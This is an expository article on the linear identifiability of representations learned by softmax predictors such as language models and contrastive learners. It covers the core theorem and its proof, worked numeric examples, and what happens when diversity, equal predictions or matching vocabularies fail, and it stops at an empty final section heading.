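# Linear identifiability of representations learned by next-token prediction and contrastive objectives

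## What does it mean to identify a representation up to a linear map?

A representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before it produces its output. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data generally end up with different vectors for the same input. Identifiability theory, which comes from statistics, studies whether the data and the training task determine the representation, and up to what kind of transformation. A large class of models includes language models, image classifiers and many contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to pick the true partner of an input from a set of distractors. For these models, the predictions determine the representation up to an invertible linear map, provided the model's vectors are varied enough. If two such networks make the same predictions, multiplying one network's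 vectors by a single fixed matrix gives the other's.

### The softmax predictor

A language model takes in a stretch of text x, the context, and gives a probability for every possible next token y, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most of the computation goes into turning the context into a single vector f(x), the final hidden vector of the network. The output layer is a matrix with one row g(y) for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by the inner product f(x)·g(y), exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

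p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

This last operation is the softmax function, and a model of this form is a softmax predictor. The vector f(x) is the embedding of the context and g(y) is the unembedding of the token. (Much writing on language models uses "embedding" for the vectors that the network looks up for its input tokens. Here the word always means the vector just before the output layer.)

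Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) pointed out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that many systems share this form. In the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, f is a transformer network that processes the preceding tokens, and g is a lookup table. BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, has the same structure, with the incomplete sentence as x. In an image classifier, y runs over the class labels. In contrastive learning, y may be an image patch, a second network computes g(y), and the sum in the denominator runs over the true partner and a fresh sample of distractors instead of a fixed vocabulary. A separate bias for each output also fits the formula, since one can append a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y).

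The predictions depend on f and g only through their inner products, so models with different vectors can make the same predictions. For example, take a model with two-dimensional vectors and three tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "the". For a context with embedding (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second model adds the second coordinate of every embedding to the first, so this context has the embedding (3, 1), and its unembeddings are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its scores are again 2, 1 and 0. The two models give the same probabilities for every context, so their predictions can't distinguish them on any text. But the first coordinate of an embedding in the second model is the sum of both coordinates in the first model, so a researcher who studies "coordinate one" studies a different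 quantity in each.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix A. Replace f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, and the inner products stay as they were:

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

Adding the same vector c to all unembeddings also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it adds f(x)·c to every score for a given context, and dividing by the total cancels that amount. Every set of predictions can therefore be produced by infinitely many softmax predictors. The linear identifiability theorem rules out predictors that make the same predictions but whose embeddings are related nonlinearly, provided that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span the whole space.

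### From weights to functions

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only when θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, an endless run of tosses reveals it, so the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same distribution of data. A better estimation algorithm would not help, because the model itself makes these settings indistinguishable.

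The data from the simulated coin determine the ratio of μ to σ, but not their individual values. Such parameters are called identifiable up to an equivalence class, which means that the data determine which class the parameters belong to (here, all pairs with the same ratio) but not which member of the class they are.

The weights of a neural network fail the strict definition, as Roeder and colleagues explain. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of n neurons can be reordered in n! ways, so equal distributions do not imply equal weights. This hardly matters to anyone who wants to use or interpret the representation, because two sets of weights that compute the same f are interchangeable.

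Roeder and colleagues accordingly moved the question from the weights to the functions f and g. They treat two models as equivalent if f′(x) = Af(x) and g′(y) = Bg(y) for all inputs and outputs, with A and B invertible matrices, and they call a family of models linearly identifiable if equal distributions imply this equivalence. The common shift c slips through their definition, since it alters g by an addition and not by a matrix. It is safer to state the relation for differences between unembeddings, where the shift drops out:

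f′(x) = Af(x) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀))

Two models that satisfy both equations with one matrix A are linearly equivalent.

### How much ambiguity can remain

"Up to a linear map" is one of several possible degrees of identification. Suppose that two models make the same predictions and that some map h turns the embeddings of one into those of the other. The narrower the class of maps that h can belong to, the more we can conclude about the features a representation encodes, which are properties of the input such as the language of a text.

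| What h can be | What a reader of features can still conclude |
|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Which inputs the representation keeps apart, but nothing about how it arranges them |
| An invertible linear map | Whether a linear readout can recover a feature, and which differences between inputs are parallel |
| A rotation or reflection | Also how long the vectors are, and what distances and angles lie between them |
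| A signed permutation (a reordering of coordinates with some signs flipped) | Also what each single coordinate encodes |

Each class in the table contains the one below it, and the purpose determines how narrow a class is needed. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) is about networks of hidden causes in which every variable is a vector. The aim there is to recover each vector as a block, so recovery up to an arbitrary invertible map is enough. Recovering a vector's separate components requires more assumptions, such as sparsity or data from several distributions.

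At the other end, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, regard signed permutations as an ambiguity that generally cannot be removed. If one coordinate encodes an object's horizontal position in a picture, there is no good reason to count it from left to right rather than right to left, or to list it first. These choices matter little. The gap between the second and fourth rows matters far more, because people who inspect a network usually want to say what a given coordinate stands for, and a linear map can mix all the coordinates.

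### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

Nelson and colleagues formally define two senses of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the model's expected loss (its average loss on unlimited data), some map in the class turns one setting's representation into the other's. It is structurally identifiable up to that class if, for every such setting, some map in the class turns the learned representation into u, the hidden factors that generated the data. Both definitions include an error tolerance ε, and exact identifiability is the case ε = 0.

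For a language model, identifiability in the statistical sense means that separate training runs that reach the optimum learn the same embeddings, up to the stated maps. In the structural sense, it means that those embeddings match the factors that produced the text, such as its topic, its tense and the writer's attitude. The structural claim requires an assumption about how text is produced. The statistical claim instead requires a reason why optimal models make the same predictions, because the linear identifiability theorem applies only to models that do. According to Nelson and colleagues, optimal models make the same predictions if each context has a unique best approximation to the true next-token distribution among those the output layer can express, and the network can attain it. This approximation may still differ from the true distribution.

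When ε is zero, the structural sense implies the statistical one. If h(f) = u for one trained model and h′(f′) = u for another, then f = h⁻¹(h′(f′)), so a map of the same class relates the two representations. The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with an ordinary regression. Suppose y is x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. With unlimited data, every fit gives slope 1 and intercept −1/6, which is the straight line nearest to the parabola. The result is perfectly reproducible, but it doesn't recover the parabola that generated the data.

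Nelson and colleagues trace the statistical sense to mathematical statistics and the structural sense to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl in 1950 assumed that the true structure lay within the model and asked whether it could be determined from the data. Later work has used the two senses "somewhat interchangeably". This could lead to overstatement, because without the qualifier, a theorem that trained models agree with one another sounds like a theorem that they have found the real factors behind the data.

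### Origin in independent component analysis

The mathematics behind these results came from a problem in signal processing. Several sources, such as people talking in a room, produce signals s₁, …, sₙ, and each microphone records a mixture of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering the sources from the recordings alone, assuming the sources are statistically independent.

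When the mixing is linear, x = Ms with M invertible, whether the sources can be recovered depends on their distribution. If the sources are independent standard Gaussians and M is a rotation, the density of x is proportional to exp(−½‖x‖²). This density does not depend on M, so the data carry no information about the rotation. Independent non-Gaussian sources can be recovered up to order, scale and sign. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian linear combinations of the components of x are the sources.

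If the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, the problem has no unique solution. A construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues credit to Darmois in 1952 shows why. Suppose the observations are people's heights and weights. Replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. Within every height group the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so percentile and height are independent. Together they also determine the original data, so they qualify as a pair of independent sources. But starting from weight, or from some nonlinear combination of weight and height, would have produced a different independent pair. Knowing the distribution of the true sources doesn't help, because one can stretch each false source until its distribution fits. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised the construction and showed that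 there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes that these solutions have no trivial relation to one another. Since each solution determines the original data, an invertible map connects any two of them, but that map need not be linear. The problem therefore belongs in the top row of the table, since two solutions can each split the data into independent parts without their first parts representing the same thing.

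The impossibility holds for the unrestricted problem, and there are two ways around it. The first is to restrict the mixing process. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions on the mixing alone can make the sources recoverable, up to their order and a separate invertible distortion of each. The second is to use side information, an observed variable that changes the distributions of the sources but leaves them independent of one another at each of its values. Each value then imposes its own independence constraints, and a false solution that satisfies the constraints for one value will generally violate those for another.

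The second route led to the theorems on predictive models. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) used the time-series segment each observation came from as side information, and trained a network to guess it. The classifier was a softmax over inner products, with time segments in place of tokens, and it recovered fixed nonlinear functions of the sources up to an invertible linear map and a shift. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extended the approach to almost any side information, including class labels or text that accompanies an image.

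The earlier theorems assumed that independent hidden variables had generated the data through an invertible function. In 2020, Roeder, Metz and Kingma dropped this assumption and extended the approach to general predictive models. They kept the core of the argument, in which equal predictions yield a system of linear equations between two representations. Their theorem therefore covers language models, even though nobody can write down a credible list of independent sources for the training text. Because its premises include no hidden factors, the theorem is statistical rather than structural. It can relate two trained models to each other, but it cannot relate either model to the causes of the text.

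## Why do two models with the same predictions have linearly related representations?

In a softmax predictor, the logarithm of the ratio between two output probabilities is a linear function of the embedding. Two models with the same predictions have the same log-ratios, so each pair of outputs gives one linear equation relating their embeddings. If enough of these equations are independent, one model's embedding equals a fixed matrix times the other's. Roeder and colleagues proved the theorem this way. Later papers kept the argument but weakened the theorem's assumptions and sharpened its conclusion.

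### The theorem

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two softmax predictors with the same set of outputs and the same width M, where the width is the number of coordinates in each embedding and unembedding. Pick any output y₀ as a reference point, called the pivot, and write the unembedding differences as

d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) and d′(y) = g′(y) − g′(y₀)

Suppose that (f, g) satisfies the diversity condition: its embeddings f(x) span the whole M-dimensional space, and so do its differences d(y). Then the two models give the same probability to every output in every context if and only if there is an invertible matrix A such that, for all x and y,

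f′(x) = A f(x) and d′(y) = A⁻ᵀ d(y)

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove the theorem in this form in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). They note that the networks behind f and f′ can differ in depth and architecture, as long as the width and the outputs match. The theorem covers only the vectors just before the output layer. Earlier layers affect the predictions through further nonlinear steps. For these layers, Nelson and colleagues prove only approximate agreement, with an error that depends on how strongly the later layers distort distances.

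The "if" direction holds because A and its inverse transpose cancel in every inner product, as the previous section showed. The "only if" direction is harder to prove.

### The proof

Suppose the two models make the same predictions. One can't simply equate their scores, f(x)·g(y) and f′(x)·g′(y), because the softmax ignores any amount that a model adds to all the scores for a context. Ratios of probabilities avoid this problem. Within one model,

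p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)) = exp(f(x)·d(y))

The normaliser, which is the sum in the denominator of the softmax, is the same for y and y₀, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·d(y)

The left-hand side depends only on the predictions, which the two models share. Therefore, for every x and y,

f(x)·d(y) = f′(x)·d′(y)

For a given output this is a single equation between two vectors with M coordinates each, so it can't determine one from the other. But the diversity condition provides M outputs y₁, …, y_M whose differences d(y₁), …, d(y_M) are linearly independent. Let L be the M × M matrix with these differences as its columns, and let L′ be the matrix with the corresponding differences from the other model. The M equations then combine into

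Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

Roeder and colleagues assume that the differences are independent in both models, so that L and L′ both have inverses. Multiplying by the inverse of L′ᵀ gives

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ

The matrix A is built only from unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. It is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices.

The vector Lᵀ f(x) is a list of M log-ratios that anyone could calculate from the output probabilities alone. Both models give the same list, and each model's embedding is a linear recoding of it, so the two embeddings are linear recodings of each other. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If its unembeddings satisfy the condition, 768 well-chosen log-ratios determine a context's embedding up to a linear map, and the remaining log-ratios are fixed linear combinations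 of those 768.

The unembeddings follow by substitution. Putting f′(x) = A f(x) into the equation for a single output gives

f(x)·d(y) = (A f(x))·d′(y) = f(x)·(Aᵀ d′(y))

The vector d(y) − Aᵀ d′(y) is therefore orthogonal to every embedding. The embeddings span the space, so this vector is zero. Hence d(y) = Aᵀ d′(y), or equivalently d′(y) = A⁻ᵀ d(y), which completes the proof.

In the original theorem, Roeder and colleagues concluded that f′ = A f and g′ = B g for two invertible matrices A and B, but left the relation between A and B open. In the tied form, the matrix that relates the embeddings also determines how the unembedding differences change.

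### A worked example

Take a model of width two with three outputs, a, b and c, and these unembeddings:

g(a) = (0, 0), g(b) = (1, 0), g(c) = (0, 1)

A context x₁ has the embedding f(x₁) = (1, 2). The scores for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Now build another model with the matrix A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row. Its inverse transpose is [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]]. The new vectors are

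f′(x₁) = (4, 2), g′(a) = (0, 0), g′(b) = (0.5, −0.5), g′(c) = (0, 1)

The score for b is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, the score for c is 2, and the score for a is still 0. The probabilities are the same as before.

To recover A, imagine that someone has both models but doesn't know how they are related. Call the coordinates of an arbitrary embedding (u, v) in the original model and (u′, v′) in the new one. The log-ratio of b to a is u in the original model and 0.5u′ − 0.5v′ in the new one. The log-ratio of c to a is v in the original and v′ in the new. Since the predictions agree,

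u = 0.5u′ − 0.5v′ and v = v′

Solving for the new coordinates gives u′ = 2u + v and v′ = v, and the coefficients are the rows of A.

The embeddings of x₁ alone don't determine the matrix, because many matrices send (1, 2) to (4, 2). The choice of pivot doesn't affect the result. With b as the pivot, L has columns (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and L′ has columns (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The product L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is again [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Nielsen and colleagues prove that every valid choice of pivot and outputs produces the same matrix. This follows because two matrices are equal if they agree on vectors that span the space.

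The theorem is about differences between unembeddings because adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the predictions. If we add (1, 1) to each of the new model's unembeddings, they become (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 2), and all three scores for x₁ rise by 6.

No matrix B can turn the original unembeddings into these shifted ones, because every matrix sends g(a) = (0, 0) to (0, 0), and the shifted vector for a is (1, 1). The conclusion g′ = B g in the 2020 paper is therefore slightly too strong. Its proof appends a 1 to every unembedding and later deletes the matrix column that multiplies this 1, which drops the shift. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives the correct relation, g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + b for some fixed vector b. The convention of subtracting each model's average unembedding from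 all its unembeddings makes b zero.

### The diversity condition

The proof needs M independent unembedding differences. A model with K outputs has K − 1 differences from the pivot, so K must be at least M + 1. A ten-class classifier can meet this requirement only if its embeddings have at most nine coordinates. In the example, if output c were removed, no probability would depend on the second coordinate of the embedding, so another model could distort that coordinate in any way without changing a prediction.

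GPT-2's vocabulary is many times larger than its width, and Nielsen and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that the model easily satisfies the condition. But having enough outputs is necessary, not sufficient, since 50,000 unembeddings could all lie in a small subspace. Roeder and colleagues also argue that if a network's initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that M given differences are exactly linearly dependent is zero, and they assume the same holds after training. This argument is sound for an untrained network but less convincing for a trained one, because training could push the unembeddings towards a smaller subspace. Exact independence is also a weak guarantee in practice, because when L′ is invertible but nearly singular, its inverse magnifies any small disagreement between the predictions.

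The original theorem required diversity of both models. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, state it with the condition on only one of them, provided that the widths are equal. To see why this is enough, suppose we know only that (f, g) is diverse. Then L has an inverse, but L′ might not, so we solve the combined equation in the other direction:

f(x) = C f′(x), with C = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ

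We still need to show that C is invertible. We choose M contexts whose embeddings in (f, g) are linearly independent. Let N be the matrix with these embeddings as columns, and let N′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. Then N = C N′. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and N has rank M, so C and N′ have rank M too. Both are therefore invertible, and A is the inverse of C. L′ᵀ = Lᵀ C is also invertible, because it is a product of invertible matrices. The other model is therefore diverse too, so diversity only needs to be checked for one of the two models.

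This argument requires the two models to have the same width. If the other model were wider, C would have more columns than rows and could not have an inverse. We could still compute f from f′, but f′ might contain extra information that doesn't affect the predictions. If the other model were narrower, N′ would have fewer than M rows, and C N′ could not have rank M, so a softmax predictor cannot reproduce the predictions of a wider one that is diverse.

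Papers differ in what they require of the embeddings. The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues requires the embeddings themselves to span the space, whereas the 2025 paper requires the differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a pivot context to span it. The requirement on differences is stricter and rules out models with an output bias. The constant coordinate of 1 that carries the bias becomes zero in every difference, so the differences never span the space, although the embeddings may. The 2026 requirement is therefore the useful one for these models. The matrix A must preserve the constant coordinate, so the rest of the embedding is determined up to an invertible linear map plus a fixed shift.

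### Which models the theorem covers

The table gives the parts for six of the systems that Roeder and colleagues rewrote in the softmax form.

| System | What f computes a vector from | What g assigns a vector to | What the denominator sums over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style language model | The preceding tokens | The next token | The vocabulary |
| BERT | A text with some tokens blanked out | The token missing at one position | The vocabulary |
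| Classifier | An image or other input | A class label | All classes |
| Contrastive predictive coding | The earlier patches of an image | A later patch | The true patch and sampled distractors |
| Quick-thought vectors | A sentence | A neighbouring sentence | A set of candidate sentences |
| N-pair metric learning | An example | Another example of the same class | One match and several mismatches |

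Marconato and colleagues write out the GPT case in full for GPT-J, an open language model, with the output bias as an extra coordinate. BERT predicts several missing tokens at once but treats them as independent given the visible text. Each missing token therefore has its own softmax, and f(x) is the vector the transformer computes at that token's position. In a classifier, f is all the layers before the last, and the last layer has a weight vector for each class.

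In contrastive predictive coding, one network summarises the patches up to position t in a vector c, and another encodes the patch k positions later as a vector z. The score is z·(Wc), where W is a matrix learned for that distance k, and the loss, called InfoNCE, rewards picking the true patch. Setting f(x) = Wc and g(y) = z gives the softmax form, so the theorem concerns Wc. It extends to c itself only if W is invertible.

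Unlike a fixed vocabulary, sampled distractors limit which pairs of outputs the proof can use, because the normaliser cancels only between two candidates that appear in the same set. Roeder and colleagues require M suitable pairs for each context, but strictly, the contexts must also share enough of these pairs. Suppose a system compares English sentences only with English distractors and French sentences only with French ones. One could transform all the English vectors with one matrix and all the French vectors with a different one, applying the inverse transpose on the output side each time, without changing any score. But if the embeddings of each language span the space, no single matrix would relate the new embeddings to the old. Contrastive predictive coding avoids this problem because it samples its distractors independently of the context, so its contexts share pairs.

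In N-pair metric learning, one network computes both f and g, which gives a stronger result. If two such models make the same predictions, both A and A⁻ᵀ must map the differences between one model's vectors to the corresponding differences in the other. Since these differences span the space, A = A⁻ᵀ, so AᵀA is the identity matrix and A can only be a rotation or a reflection.

Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, scores pairs by inner products but falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score. The outputs don't have to form a finite list. Nelson and colleagues restate the result for exponential families, in which the log-probability is an inner product between a function of x and a function of y, minus a normaliser that depends only on x. The same subtraction removes this normaliser.

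### What the theorem assumes about the world

The proof used the softmax form, the equality of the predictions and the diversity condition. It did not use the distribution of the data or require the predictions to be correct, so the theorem also applies to two models that make exactly the same mistakes. Marconato and colleagues describe their analysis as agnostic about the process that generates language, and they posit no unobserved variables.

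The theorem supports a claim about hidden factors only with an added assumption. Suppose the true next-token probabilities came from a softmax over hidden vectors f*(x) and g*(y) that had the same width as the model and satisfied the diversity condition. The process that produces the text would then be one of the two softmax predictors in the theorem, so a language model that matched the true probabilities exactly would have embeddings equal to f*(x) up to an invertible matrix. Whether text arises in anything like this way is an empirical question.

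## What happens when the theorem's conditions fail?

The linear identifiability theorem has two premises, diversity and equal predictions, and real models can violate either. An image classifier with ten classes and 512-dimensional embeddings violates diversity. Its unembedding differences span at most nine dimensions, and the class probabilities depend only on the embedding's component in those dimensions. The other dimensions, at least 503 of them, could hold any function of the image without changing the probabilities. Language models, by contrast, usually have far more tokens than dimensions.

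When the diversity condition fails, a weaker form of the theorem still holds. It covers the part of the representation that affects the predictions, and it also applies to models of different widths. The theorem is harder to repair when the models' predictions differ, because the proof starts from equal predictions.

### The part of an embedding that matters

Let F be the span of the embeddings f(x), and G the span of the unembedding differences d(y). Diversity means that F and G are both the whole representation space. Marconato and colleagues drop this requirement and ask which parts of F and G still matter. The log-ratio between two outputs is f(x)·d(y), so any part of f(x) orthogonal to G contributes nothing to it, and neither does any part of d(y) orthogonal to F.

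To remove these parts, let U be the space obtained by projecting G orthogonally onto F, and V the space obtained by projecting F onto G. With P_U and P_V for the projections onto them, Marconato and colleagues prove that

f(x)·d(y) = (P_U f(x))·(P_V d(y))

U and V always have the same dimension, which is the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of F minus the dimension of the part of F orthogonal to G, so it never exceeds the width.

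For example, take a model of width three with axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, where F is the span of e₁ and e₂, and G is the span of e₁ and e₃. Every embedding has the form (a, b, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (p, 0, q), so their inner product is ap. Only the first coordinate affects the predictions, and the effective complexity is one. The coordinate b can be any function of the input. In one model it might be the length of the text, and in another it might be 1 if the text has an odd number of commas and 0 otherwise. The two models can make identical predictions although no linear map relates their embeddings. (Marconato and colleagues use the same spaces as an example, but a misprint there puts e₂ in place of e₁ in the projection onto G.)

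Here U and V both equal the intersection of F and G, but that isn't true in general. Suppose that in a model of width two, every embedding is a multiple of (1, 0) and every unembedding difference is a multiple of (1, 1). F and G then share only the zero vector, but the embeddings still affect the predictions because (a, 0)·(p, p) = ap. Projecting G onto F gives all of F, so the effective complexity is again one.

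A direction can also be irrelevant to the predictions when the unembeddings are far from zero along it. In a counterexample by Marconato and colleagues, three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, and the softmax cancels it. Adding a cosine term to that coordinate therefore distorts the embeddings nonlinearly without changing the predictions.

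### Extended linear equivalence

Let (f′, g′) be another model with the same outputs, perhaps of a different width, and let U′ and V′ be its relevant subspaces. The two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices A and B such that, for all x and y,

P_U′ f′(x) = A P_U f(x)

P_V′ d′(y) = B P_V d(y)

AᵀB = P_U P_V

A must be invertible as a map from U to U′, and B as a map from V to V′. The third equation makes the changes from A and B cancel in every inner product. If the models have equal width and both are diverse, all four subspaces are the whole space and the projections have no effect. Then AᵀB is the identity, so B is the inverse transpose of A, and the definition reduces to ordinary linear equivalence.

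Marconato and colleagues prove that two softmax predictors have the same distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. Substituting the three equations into the inner product proves the "if" direction. The converse starts from the same combined equation as the earlier proof, except that L and L′ now have all the unembedding differences as columns:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

Without diversity, Lᵀ may have no inverse, because it sends any part of the embedding orthogonal to G to zero. A pseudo-inverse, a matrix that reverses another as far as possible, still recovers the rest of the embedding. This is enough to compute P_U f(x), because U is what remains of F after removing the directions orthogonal to G. For the same reason, the right-hand side depends on f′(x) only through P_U′ f′(x), so P_U f(x) is a linear function of P_U′ f′(x). Exchanging the two models gives a linear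 function in the other direction, and the two functions are inverses because the projected embeddings span U and U′. A similar argument for the unembeddings gives B.

If the ten-class classifier's embeddings span all 512 dimensions but its unembedding differences span only nine, the predictions determine a nine-dimensional projection of the embedding, up to an invertible 9 × 9 matrix, and do not constrain the other 503 dimensions. Trained networks may still agree in those dimensions, but the theorem would not explain why. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm could favour some of the equivalent models over others.

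### Models of different width

The theorem implies that models with equal predictions have equal effective complexity. This also follows directly from the table of log-ratios f(x)·d(y), which has a row for each context x and a column for each output y. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is the effective complexity. Two models with the same probabilities have the same table and therefore the same rank.

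If two language models with widths of 768 and 1,024 are both diverse, their tables have ranks 768 and 1,024, so their predictions can't be identical, whatever the training data. The wider model could match the narrower one only if at least 256 of its dimensions had no effect on its predictions. Extended linear equivalence allows different widths, but if large vocabularies make language models diverse, as Nielsen and colleagues expect, no two models of different widths satisfy it exactly.

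Marconato and colleagues describe a case in which two models of different width both reproduce the true distribution of text, so they make the same predictions and the theorem applies. Both models can reproduce that distribution only if the true log-ratio table has a rank no larger than the smaller width.

Whether text has such a low rank is an old question about the "softmax bottleneck", the limit that a model's width places on its possible predictions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states that a model of width D produces a table of log-probabilities with rank at most D + 1. The scores have rank at most D, and subtracting the logarithm of the normaliser from each row adds at most one. Despite this limit, even a model with two dimensions can in principle pick out the most likely token in every context and give it a probability as close as desired to the true one. Two models can therefore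 agree on every top choice without having the same log-ratios, and then the theorem doesn't apply to them.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured how wide a language model needs to be in practice by freezing several pretrained models and training new output layers of limited rank on their embeddings, using roughly 150 million tokens. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This suggests that a model of width 768 has too few dimensions to reproduce the distribution of text.

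At larger widths the limit seems to matter less. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with the frequencies at which tokens follow each context in the training data. The match was almost exact for about a fifth of the sampled contexts but poor for many others. To test whether the bottleneck was responsible, Izzo fitted a free vector to each of about 84,000 contexts and to each token, without a transformer. Vectors with 2,560 coordinates, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, matched the frequencies far better than even the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

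So the rank limit explains little of the mismatch on this sample. Izzo leaves open whether this holds for many more contexts, and the models made about 300 billion predictions in training. A close fit also doesn't prove that the true table has rank 2,560, because a table of much higher rank can be close to one of low rank. The exact theorem for models of different widths requires the true table itself to have low rank.

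### When no model can match the data

A model family is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true distribution. Misspecification alone doesn't necessarily break identifiability, because optimal models can still share one best approximation to the truth. But Nelson and colleagues define this approximation for a given set of unembeddings. Training also chooses the unembeddings, and two different sets can be equally good.

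Suppose there are three contexts and three tokens, and each context is followed by its own token with probability 0.8 and by each of the others with probability 0.1. The narrowest model that can reproduce these probabilities exactly has width two. One reasonable width-one model gives the contexts the embeddings 1.34, −1.34 and 0, and the tokens the unembeddings 1, −1 and 0. It separates the first two contexts and gives all tokens equal probability in the third. Its average loss is about 0.82, compared with 1.10 for a model that always gives the tokens equal probability.

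Shifting the labels of the contexts and tokens by one place gives a new model which, by symmetry, has the same loss. It separates the second context from the third. Its embeddings are 0, 1.34 and −1.34, which are not a multiple of the old ones.

The best width-one model has the same problem, whatever its exact numbers are. Shifting its labels gives another model with the same loss, and the two could make the same predictions only if the original treated all three contexts alike. The only width-one model that does so gives every token equal probability, and it isn't the best. Perfectly trained models can therefore differ in their predictions, and their embeddings need not be linearly related. Real text is unlikely to have such an exact symmetry, so the example isn't evidence that language models have several distinct optima. But when the width is too small, the assumption that there is a single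 best approximation needs its own justification.

A different problem arises when some token never follows a certain context. No model then minimizes the loss, so identifiability results about optimal models do not apply. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so lowering the absent token's score always reduces the loss a little further. With two tokens, of which only one ever occurs, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score of the token that occurs minus the score of the other. The loss is about 0.0067 at s = 5 and 0.000045 at s = 10, and it does not reach zero at any finite s.

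Nelson and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that any token might come next in any context. Marconato and colleagues think that some sequences have probability zero in real text, which would make every softmax predictor misspecified. Nelson and colleagues' assumption is defensible for an idealised source of text, since typing errors and quotations make almost any continuation possible, but it is false for a finite training set. Izzo points out that strings of 20 or more tokens seldom recur in Pythia's training data, except as parts of longer duplicated passages. In most contexts, then, one token has an observed frequency of 1 and every other token has a frequency of 0. A sufficiently flexible network could keep lowering its loss on such data indefinitely, so the trained model depends on when training stops.

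### Different vocabularies

The theorem compares the two models' probabilities for each output, so both models must have the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities. The proof still works if the two models agree on all log-ratios between shared tokens and G is restricted to the differences between those tokens.

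However, these log-ratios may differ between good models with different vocabularies. Suppose one vocabulary has separate tokens for "play" and "playing", while the other has to build "playing" from "play" and "ing". The second model's probability for "play" includes the cases where the text continues with "playing", but the first model's doesn't. So the two models can assign different probabilities to a token they share even if they assign the same probability to every piece of text.

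### Imperfect optimisation

Even with the same width, vocabulary and data, training runs don't reach identical predictions. Izzo measured the differences between PolyPythias, which are Pythia models trained on the same corpus but with different initial weights and data order, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no outcome in common.

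For each size, Izzo compared the models with one fully trained model of that size. The most common distance was moderate, but a second group of contexts had distances near zero, and this group grew over training. Larger models agreed more closely from run to run. For the models with 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than a model differed from the frequencies in the training data. For the two largest sizes compared, two runs differed from each other less than a model differed from those frequencies.

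The premise of equal predictions is therefore false for these models at every size Izzo compared. The exact theorem alone can't explain any similarity between their embeddings.

### What masked prediction leaves undetermined

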